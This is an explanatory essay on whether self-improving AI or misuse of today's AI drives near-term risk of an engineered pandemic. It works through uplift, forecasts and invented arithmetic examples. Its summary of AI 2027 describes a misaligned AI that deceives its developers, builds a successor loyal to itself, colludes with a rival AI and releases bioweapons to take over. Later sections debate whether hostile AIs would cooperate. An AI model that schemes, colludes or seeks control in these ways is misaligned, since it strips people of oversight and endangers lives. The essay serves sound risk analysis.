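# Self-Improving AI, Present-Day Misuse and Biological Catastrophe: Which Framing and Which Forecasts Hold Up

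## What the dispute is about

Biologists now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work. Chatbots summarise papers and suggest why an experiment failed, and more specialised models predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones. Most of this work serves medicine and basic science, but the same tools could also help a person or group that wants to start a deadly outbreak. Scientists, AI companies and governments have argued since the early 2020s about how serious that risk is.

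The dispute is about both the cause and the size of the danger. Some people think AI could make a biological catastrophe more likely through systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human scientists. Others are more worried about people misusing ordinary AI of the kind already on sale, and still others think AI hardly raises the risk at all. A biological catastrophe here means a human-caused outbreak that kills more than 100,000 people, and the near term means the years up to about 2030. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different claims.

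### The terms

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the method to build a successor, and the successor finds a further saving that the first model would have missed. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both a system that edits its own files and a system that builds a new one as recursive self-improvement. A stricter usage, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, requires the change to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its score on some task.

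An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating without extra human effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) imagine years of advances happening in months or less. Each advance tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if a growing workforce of AI researchers more than makes up for that difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. AI could therefore keep improving AI for years without an explosion, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field still divided on whether one is possible. "Singularity"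 is an older word for the end state of such a process, and "singularity framing" means treating an intelligence explosion as the central driver of a risk.

People use two broad kinds of AI in biology. A language model learns mainly from text. Someone can ask ChatGPT why a cell culture died and get an answer in ordinary prose. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The output can be hard to interpret. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results.

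Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tool" to distinguish these tools from language models, because he thought the two carry different dangers. Language models may give more people existing abilities, while design tools may extend what the most skilled people can do. The distinction has since become less clear, because general-purpose AI agents can now run specialised tools for a user. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point this out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but add that there is little research on how much it helps beginners.

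Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise with the internet and 20 of 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is twofold, or ten percentage points. If the numbers were 1 and 2, the uplift would still be twofold but only one percentage point, so it helps to have both figures. A chatbot may give accurate and alarming answers and still provide no uplift if the same person would have found and understood the same material through a search engine.

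Uplift also depends on who receives it. Novice uplift goes to people without laboratory training, and expert uplift goes to trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that a state weapons programme may gain relatively little because it is already highly capable, but that small gain could matter more than a large gain for an amateur.

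Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, drawing up exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it can be only partly learned by reading. Sandbrink distinguishes this muscle memory from the small adjustments to a procedure that laboratory workers could describe but rarely do. An AI assistant might supply the adjustments without teaching the muscle memory. Researchers also disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely on it too heavily.

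### What "central driver" could mean

Someone who calls self-improving AI the central driver of biological risk might mean that a catastrophe cannot happen without it, only that most of the risk passes through it, or that governments and companies should organise their policy around it. These claims need different evidence, and people easily confuse them.

The necessity claim is the hardest to defend, because people could cause an epidemic without any AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the extreme scenarios seriously in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but they accept that human misuse of systems with little autonomy can do severe harm. A defender could instead make the narrower claim that ordinary AI adds nothing to the risk that existed before it, so any risk AI does add must come from an intelligence explosion. That claim is at least testable, because any substantial real-world uplift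 from today's systems would count against it.

The claim about shares is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer turns on two quantities that nobody knows well: how likely an explosion is, and how much more dangerous the world becomes if one occurs. Take some invented numbers. Say the chance of a biological catastrophe over some period is 1% without an explosion and 5% with one. If an explosion has a 10% chance of happening, the total risk is

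0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

Only the extra four points are attributable to the explosion, since the first point would have been there anyway. The explosion therefore contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points of the 1.4% total, or about 29%. If the chance of an explosion were 30% and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 2.2%, and the explosion would contribute 1.2 points, or about 55%. Two people could therefore agree completely about biology and still disagree about the main source of the risk, only because they hold different views about AI research.

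The same event can also fit both framings, because AI already does some of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026 and that by August AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If someone in 2028 misuses a model that earlier models helped to build, one camp will call this misuse of an ordinary product, the other will call it a consequence of self-improvement, and both descriptions will fit. It is more useful to ask whether a model that capable would have existed by 2028 if humans had done the research themselves. If so, self-improvement contributed little to the event. If the model would otherwise have arrived only in 2035, self-improvement brought it forward by seven years.

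The claim about policy doesn't depend on either of the other two. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to treat preparation for an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority, yet they list biological attacks among the dangers that an explosion would "dramatically bring forward", which implies that the danger would arrive eventually without one. They argue for acting now because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A person can therefore deny that self-improving AI is necessary for a biological catastrophe and still want policy to centre on it.

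Conversely, someone could reasonably believe that most of the risk involves an intelligence explosion and still spend the money elsewhere. David Manheim, the founder of a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for instance, would be worthwhile whichever account of the danger is right.

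### From one stage to the whole

A deliberate outbreak requires someone to form the intent, make a plan, acquire the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, which then has to spread. Forecasting an outbreak therefore takes more than forecasting any one of these stages. Many people have relevant training, but few seem to form the intent. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Release can be an obstacle even after a group has made a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Manheim, the toll could have been far higher, but the group had not worked out how to release it.

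The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If AI doubled the success rate in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the overall chance would double, but it would still be small if it started out very small. The stages can influence each other, however. Sandbrink suggests that more people may attempt a laboratory feat if it looks more achievable, so AI's help in the laboratory could also increase the number of people who intend to try.

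Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a simple model of the chain for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his scenario, AI coaches people through both laboratory work and planning. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly able people in the model are less inclined to try than trained biologists. Righetti's inputs are largely judgement and his ranges are very wide (0.15% to nearly 13% for the 1.05% figure), so the model is better evidence of how the stages fit together than of the true level of risk.

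A capability forecast predicts what AI will be able to do, while a risk forecast predicts how likely harm is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains both. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which anyone can check by giving a model the test. It also asked how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the virologists. The second figure is a conditional forecast, and it depends on how much the experts think that test result would change the risk in the real world.

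The forecast is hard to check. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will barely help distinguish a forecaster who said 0.3% from one who said 1.5%, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of a laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Bengio, Clare and colleagues identify the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence. Some of that gap will not close soon, because law, treaties and ethics limit what researchers may test.

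### How many deaths

A biological catastrophe is defined here as one that kills at least 100,000 people. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. Other writers use different thresholds. Righetti defines an epidemic as anything that spreads from person to person and causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, and he estimates that an attack that caused one would kill between 100,000 and ten million people.

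The death threshold matters when people compare forecasts. Every outbreak that kills a million people also kills 100,000, so reaching a higher threshold can't be more likely than reaching a lower one. If one person gives a 1% chance to an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths and another gives 1% to one with at least 100,000, the second person is more pessimistic.

An epidemic that kills a million people differs from one that kills 100,000 mostly in how easily the disease spreads, how deadly it is and how fast health authorities respond. Extinction is a different kind of claim, because human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts it has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could help cause a terrible epidemic does not explain this. *What do XPT results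 tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 asked separate questions about catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens.

The answer to the opening question may depend on the death toll being considered. Wider access to existing abilities most directly affects whether an outbreak that kills 100,000 people happens at all. Extinction would probably require something beyond present science, so the speed at which AI advances science matters more to that risk. A person could consistently believe that misuse of ordinary AI accounts for most of the near-term risk of 100,000 deaths and that self-improving AI accounts for most of the much smaller risk of extinction.

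## The case that self-improving AI is the main source of biological risk

People who see self-improving AI as the main biological danger usually start from an argument about machines. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Neither man was writing about epidemics, but later writers added engineered disease as one of the ways that era might end.

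### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the modern argument has five premises.

1. AI systems come to do most of the research that produces better AI.
2. Within months or a few years, the resulting systems surpass human scientists in most fields.
3. Biology is one of those fields.
4. These systems, or the people who direct them, can make disease agents worse than any in nature.
5. The world builds defences more slowly than the new agents appear.

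If all five are true, there will be a period in which people or AI systems could cause an epidemic far worse than any in history, and nobody could reliably stop it. The argument also depends on one or the other having a motive to do so, and its supporters disagree about which. Some expect AI systems to want humans out of the way, while others worry about governments, terrorists or blackmailers who get hold of the new weapons.

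The first premise has the most direct evidence, since AI companies already report that AI does part of their research. The second is a much larger claim, and the argument depends mostly on it.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for that second premise in detail, beginning with the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows about 25-fold a year. AI's faster growth hardly affects science while AI does a tiny share of the world's research, but once AI matches the human total, all research grows at roughly AI's rate.

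More researchers don't produce proportionally more discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work and because the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from economics that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. To make progress ten times faster, effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace. After a decade, effort would be about 620 times its original level. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.

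The summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of progress in ten years even without recursive self-improvement. In the paper's conservative case, developers can no longer make training runs larger and AI does not speed up its own development, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Self-improvement would make the acceleration more extreme, but a very large supply of artificial researchers might be enough. This makes the warning harder to dismiss, but it also means that self-improvement may not be the part that matters.

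MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some experiments have to happen one after another, which weakens the calculation because extra researchers can't shorten the wait. In a version of the model built around this limit, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds up progress only slightly more than the required tenfold, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

The "century" is also an average over all of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could occur with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields moved fast enough. They expect computational biology to speed up a lot and drug development to speed up less. The average therefore doesn't show that biology would advance quickly, and laboratory work would slow an attacker as well as a vaccine developer. But if AI mainly sped up design while clinical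 trials kept their present pace, defenders would be at a disadvantage.

More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect defences to lag because human institutions don't speed up when technology does. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Institutions have struggled even at the normal pace. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators did not hold a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results were announced.

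Biological weapons are one danger among several in this account. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and they think a single release of an engineered disease could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. They give similar space to swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and machines that build objects atom by atom. They treat an AI takeover as a separate problem, so the users of these weapons would mostly be human. For example, a state might strike first because it feared losing its military advantage, or a reckless group might use a disease for blackmail. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher "for many years", but they don't estimate how much of the increase would come from biology.

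### The pandemic in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story in which the AI itself uses a biological weapon. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through a series of dated events and has two endings. In the ending called "race", the AI uses a biological weapon to cause a pandemic.

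OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. A research multiplier of 3 means the company makes three weeks' worth of progress on its methods every week. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. By then a model called Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. It is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. Staff find signs of this, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. According to the story, that is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control.

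Over the next two and a half years, the AI advises politicians, directs the construction of factories and gains influence over the military. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal and merge into a single successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities to take the land that people are using, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

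Humans have therefore lost long before the pandemic starts. The story also includes the more ordinary danger of misuse. In July 2027 outside testers find that a cheaper OpenBrain model is "scarily effective" at helping amateurs with a biological weapon, and officials fear that terrorists could destroy civilisation if they obtained a copy. No attack follows, and by December people cite the old warnings about AI and bioweapons as a reason to ignore new ones.

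The authors present this as one plausible path and say they are "not particularly attached" to it. When they published it, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were later. They also thought the progress they place in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. If it did take five times as long, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and the pandemic would fall well outside the near term.

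Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about superintelligence, argue more broadly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. The claim doesn't depend on any particular weapon. *AI 2027* makes a similar admission when it compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. One can be confident of losing without knowing how the game will go.

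### Would the defences stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a well-known objection to the story's ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He criticises the scenario for giving the leading AI almost unlimited power while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are. The scenario also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he finds it implausible that a world with such medicine would have no way to counter an epidemic.

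He lists defences that engineers are already developing, such as air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, that people might cut it threefold by isolating as soon as a sensor detected their infection, and that even a crude boost to immunity might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

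4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number falls below 1. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18, so an eighteenfold reduction in transmission would be just about enough to stop it.

These figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three measures don't overlap and that nearly everyone has them. The figures also describe existing diseases, whereas an intelligent attacker would plan around the defences. But Buterin argues that even defences that wouldn't protect everyone could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, because an attack that would probably fail in part is a bad gamble for it.

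Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes a good deal of this. He agrees that a friendly superintelligence and the company behind it could, with careful preparation, defeat any particular plan, including one that used biological weapons. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one he described, and says that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the story short. But he thinks no friendly superintelligence would exist to make those preparations. In his scenario, the leading AI companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors by 2028, and the systems that invent the new medicines and sensors are the same ones that will later attack. Those systems could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them.

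Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, doubted in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that an AI could get away with this. He argued that OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo replied that critics can already name important safeguards that AI companies neglect, yet people don't agree that the neglect proves bad intentions. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he was imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't. The disagreement is now about whether people would distrust a system that had served them well, which facts about viruses can't settle.

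Defences might also lag without any sabotage. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Buterin argues that a world with very advanced AI will be able to install sensors and filters everywhere, but that does not mean it will install them, since governments have often failed to build protection they could afford.

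### How many independent AIs?

The two men's disagreement depends largely on how many advanced AIs would not be on the attacker's side. Buterin's argument requires at least one that is nearly as capable as the leading system and arrives early enough to improve buildings and public health before an attack. He adds that the leading AI must not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, or dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

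Kokotajlo's ending requires that no friendly AI exists or that one arrives too late. He fears that a friendly system six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a system on humanity's side. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap mattered less, because the construction needed for a takeover would take years.

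The number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent AIs. Suppose five equally advanced companies each have a 30% chance of building an AI with the right goals. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five use the same methods and therefore succeed or fail together, it is 30%. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He thought Buterin's argument required many more separate centres of power than the scenario has, and he doubted that more companies would create them, since the companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

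Several hostile AIs might also cooperate. Finnveden expected them to join forces, overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson saw no reason why they should prefer each other to humans, and argued that a single defector could expose the rest. Humans could offer the defector a reward backed by laws and courts, while AIs planning to break the law would have trouble trusting each other's promises. Finnveden agreed that such deals were worth offering, but doubted that humans would offer enough to matter. The AI Futures Project scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to shape, begins with a four-way race in early 2027, so they at least take seriously the possibility of a race with several competitors.

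Which side of this exchange is right depends mostly on whether future AI systems would help people or each other. Observers can't see that yet, though they can count the leading companies and estimate the gaps between them.

### Worse before better

Biological risk could also rise without any AI turning against people. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) replies to people who want superintelligence soon to protect humanity from other dangers, especially engineered disease. According to the essay, even a leading scientist in 2026 could not make a disease that would kill everyone, because the necessary knowledge doesn't exist, but ordinary biological research would eventually supply it. Even if AI companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, a malicious scientist would still benefit from what honest laboratories had learned with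 AI's help. If humanity would have acquired the knowledge within a century without AI, and AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, the danger arrives by 2036.

A superintelligence might later remove the danger, either with very strong medical countermeasures or by controlling who can do biological research, but the risk would rise first. According to the essay, only near-complete control of science would be reliable, and people might not want to live under it.

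The conclusion is better supported for yearly risk than for total risk. Suppose that a century of research at the normal pace carries a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, or about 9.5% in total. If AI fits the same research into ten years and each discovery is as dangerous as before, the yearly risk rises to 1%, but the total stays at about 9.6%. The total would rise if people had too little time to respond to each discovery, and fall if most of the danger came from waiting years for a defence that AI could deliver sooner. The essay accepts that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research, and argues mainly that the danger would come earlier and leave less time to prepare.

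The essay also treats the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant, because the ability to cause extinction would rise from zero to above zero whichever side had the advantage. That shows that the risk would increase, but not by how much. The size of the increase depends on how well people could detect and contain an outbreak, which is what that balance describes.

Another reader objected that the essay assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it, and a second suggested that developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence. A third noted that in cybersecurity, the companies that build a powerful model can use it to repair software before attackers get access. One commenter, replying, agreed but doubted that the example applied to biology, because the United States was less able to handle a pandemic than before COVID-19. The same commenter guessed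 that some states had been able to make a world-ending disease for decades but had never wanted to. If so, faster science adds less danger than the essay supposes, although it could still enable smaller groups to make such a disease.

The argument creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to race to superintelligence. The biological danger lasts from when AI can speed up biology until something can reliably prevent an attack. A rapid intelligence explosion would shorten that period but leave less time to make sure the superintelligence had acceptable goals. According to the essay, the worlds with the least biological risk from AI are those with the most risk of an AI takeover. A delay before AI can speed up biology postpones the danger, while a later delay prolongs it but gives people more time to build defences.

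Most of the writers here who address the choice still prefer delay. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He also warns against racing China, because nobody could resist a single dominant AI if it turned out badly. Kokotajlo favours a similar policy, despite holding the opposite view of the defences. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and Larsen want an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

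### How much of the argument is about biology?

The first two premises, about AI research and scientific progress in general, would support a warning about any advanced weapon. Only the next two are about biology, though the claim about slow defences is partly biological, because vaccines and disease surveillance have their own delays.

In a takeover, an AI could kill people with weapons other than a pathogen. *AI 2027* already includes swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Demski argued in his reply to Buterin that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that humans could think of. If so, a perfect defence against disease might change how people died without saving them. The scenario is therefore mainly evidence about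 whether an AI could take control, and adds little evidence about biological risk. Someone who counts all the deaths in it as biological is classifying them by the weapon, even though controlling the AI would have prevented them.

Biological weapons are harder to replace with other weapons when the attackers are people with few resources. Large arsenals of drones or nuclear weapons require factories and a lot of money, but a contagious disease multiplies after its release. The argument that AI would make dangerous knowledge more widely available therefore applies more specifically to biology than the takeover story does. It also depends much less on self-improvement, since a model is equally useful to an attacker whether people or an AI designed it.

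## The case that misuse of existing AI is the main source

Many people who worry about AI and biology think AI could help cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. They observe that very few people have ever had both the wish to kill huge numbers of strangers and the skill to do it with a disease. If AI supplies the skill, people who already have the wish become far more dangerous. The risk then grows with each more capable model that is released.

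### Skill and motive

The idea predates chatbots. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but genetics might put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He feared a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, borrowed Joy's phrase for the best-known version of the argument, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He suggests that skill and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the discipline and training. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the skills of a trained virologist.

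Some invented numbers show how much protection a shortage of skill might provide. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if it were feasible. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people. If 200,000 of its citizens had doctorates in biology and were as likely as anyone else to have that wish, then

200,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.2

of them would be both willing and trained, so there would probably be nobody in that position. An AI that made everyone as capable as a trained biologist would raise the number from 0.2 to 300, or 1,500-fold. If Amodei is right about motives, the increase would be larger still. Righetti's risk model makes the opposite assumption, which implies a smaller one. Nobody knows the true share of people with such a wish, and no real AI makes everyone that capable.

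Amodei's examples of people who did have both are Theodore Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Kaczynski, a mathematician, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and investigators blamed Ivins, a biodefence researcher, for the anthrax letters of 2001. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks this was because they couldn't make or obtain one. Motive could also explain some of it, since a person who posts bombs or anthrax to chosen victims has little use for a disease that spreads to everyone.

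He worries most about coaching. He compares it to technical support, in which an expert talks an ordinary person through each fault as it appears, but lasting weeks or months. He says that sceptics claimed in 2023 that everything dangerous was already on Google, and later fell back on the claim that models couldn't help with the whole process. He answers the later claim by citing Anthropic's tests in mid-2025, which suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, could get through the entire process. So even on his account, the full danger from existing AI was close but had not clearly arrived.

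Amodei also expects less from defences than Buterin does, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly across whole populations. He therefore puts most of his hope in preventing attacks, at least until better technology makes defence easier.

### Would anyone do it?

According to Amodei, the best objection to his argument, and one he has rarely heard, is that people whom AI could help carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that appeal to many violent people. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals could not manage.

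He accepts that this may protect everyone, but he calls it "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists have shown more patience than loners. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 put much time and effort into their plan. He "would bet against" an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

The two positions are compatible. If an attack had a 3% chance of happening each year, betting against it in any one year would be sensible, but the chance of at least one attack in five years would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. As with the forecasts of an epidemic in 2028, a few years without an attack would be weak evidence about who was right.

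### Holding both views at once

Amodei takes self-improving AI seriously. He thinks that within one or two years the current generation of AI might build the next one autonomously. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work on its own for days or weeks, and thinks it could be one or two years away, though possibly much further. In the essay he treats an AI that turns against humanity as a separate danger, and when he discusses terrorists, he assumes people have already solved that problem.

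Amodei's biological worries support both sides of the dispute. One is that an AI could coach someone through producing a known weapon, which would require a system only somewhat better than those of early 2026, if that. The other is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems and natural predators might be unable to break down. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that mirror bacteria might be feasible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time, so self-improvement matters much more to this danger than to the first.

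Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biology at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is just as worried about misuse but more critical of stories about sudden superintelligence. In a January 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he complained that it isn't enough to write that a superintelligence makes a weapon that kills everyone. Even an AI that became superintelligent within weeks would need DNA, a laboratory, equipment and people to operate it. It might order the DNA, as a terrorist group would have to, or gain access to laboratories through a pharmaceutical company, and either route would give people a chance to stop it.

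Wiblin accepted that an extreme intelligence explosion might defeat every defence, but pointed out that AI may improve gradually. A hostile AI would then know only somewhat more than humans, and safeguards could deter it, as Buterin also argued. Measures that obstruct a human terrorist would also help against the AI.

### Beginners or trained people

People who agree that misuse is the main danger disagree about whose misuse to fear. The argument for worrying about beginners is that there are many more of them, as in the hypothetical country with 300 willing people and almost no willing biologists. Moulange thinks experts on AI and biology have focused too much on beginners, and that AI gives the most dangerous help to people who already have some skill.

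He and his colleagues compared five kinds of attacker: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of ability. They concluded that those in the middle gain most from AI help. Wiblin described this as an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success rises with expertise. People at the low end fail however much help they get, and those at the high end succeed without any.

Suppose the curve is logistic, the standard S-shape, and AI moves everybody the same distance along it. A beginner's chance might then rise from 0.7% to 1.8%, a partly trained person's from 38% to 62%, and a leading expert's from 98.2% to 99.3%. The partly trained person gains about 24 percentage points and the beginner only about one, but the beginner's chance grows by a larger factor, more than 2.5 compared with less than 2. If beginners outnumbered partly trained people by more than about 22 to one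 and were equally likely to try, the beginners would add more to the total risk. For a real weapon, however, a beginner's chance might start so near zero that multiplying it makes little difference.

The curve also depends on the task. Wiblin suggested that only a state programme could benefit from AI's help with mirror bacteria, because nobody else would come close to success. With the simplest chemical attacks, a group with some training might succeed without AI, so beginners would gain most from it. As AI improves, it also puts success within reach of people with less training, so the two sides may partly be describing different stages of AI development.

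Critics of trials with beginners argue that trained people should benefit from a model earlier, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If companies wait until beginners succeed in a laboratory, trained attackers may already have had useful help for years. The critics also cite the skill of past attackers, since Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate degrees and Ivins was a leading anthrax expert. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because unskilled people may simply have been unable to carry out such attacks. If so, past cases are a poor guide to how many would try once they could.

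The disagreement affects what researchers should measure. Those who worry mainly about novices would measure how much AI helps them, ideally in randomised trials. Moulange told Wiblin that such studies are common partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful, and partly because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, built its thresholds around novices. Most of these studies have found that AI helps novices little.

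A result like that can't rule out a small effect that would matter across a population. If AI gave each of the 300 willing people in the invented country a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected number of successes would be 0.3. That is more than the country's 0.2 willing biologists could achieve even if they never failed. A trial with 150 participants would almost certainly fail to detect a one-in-a-thousand chance.

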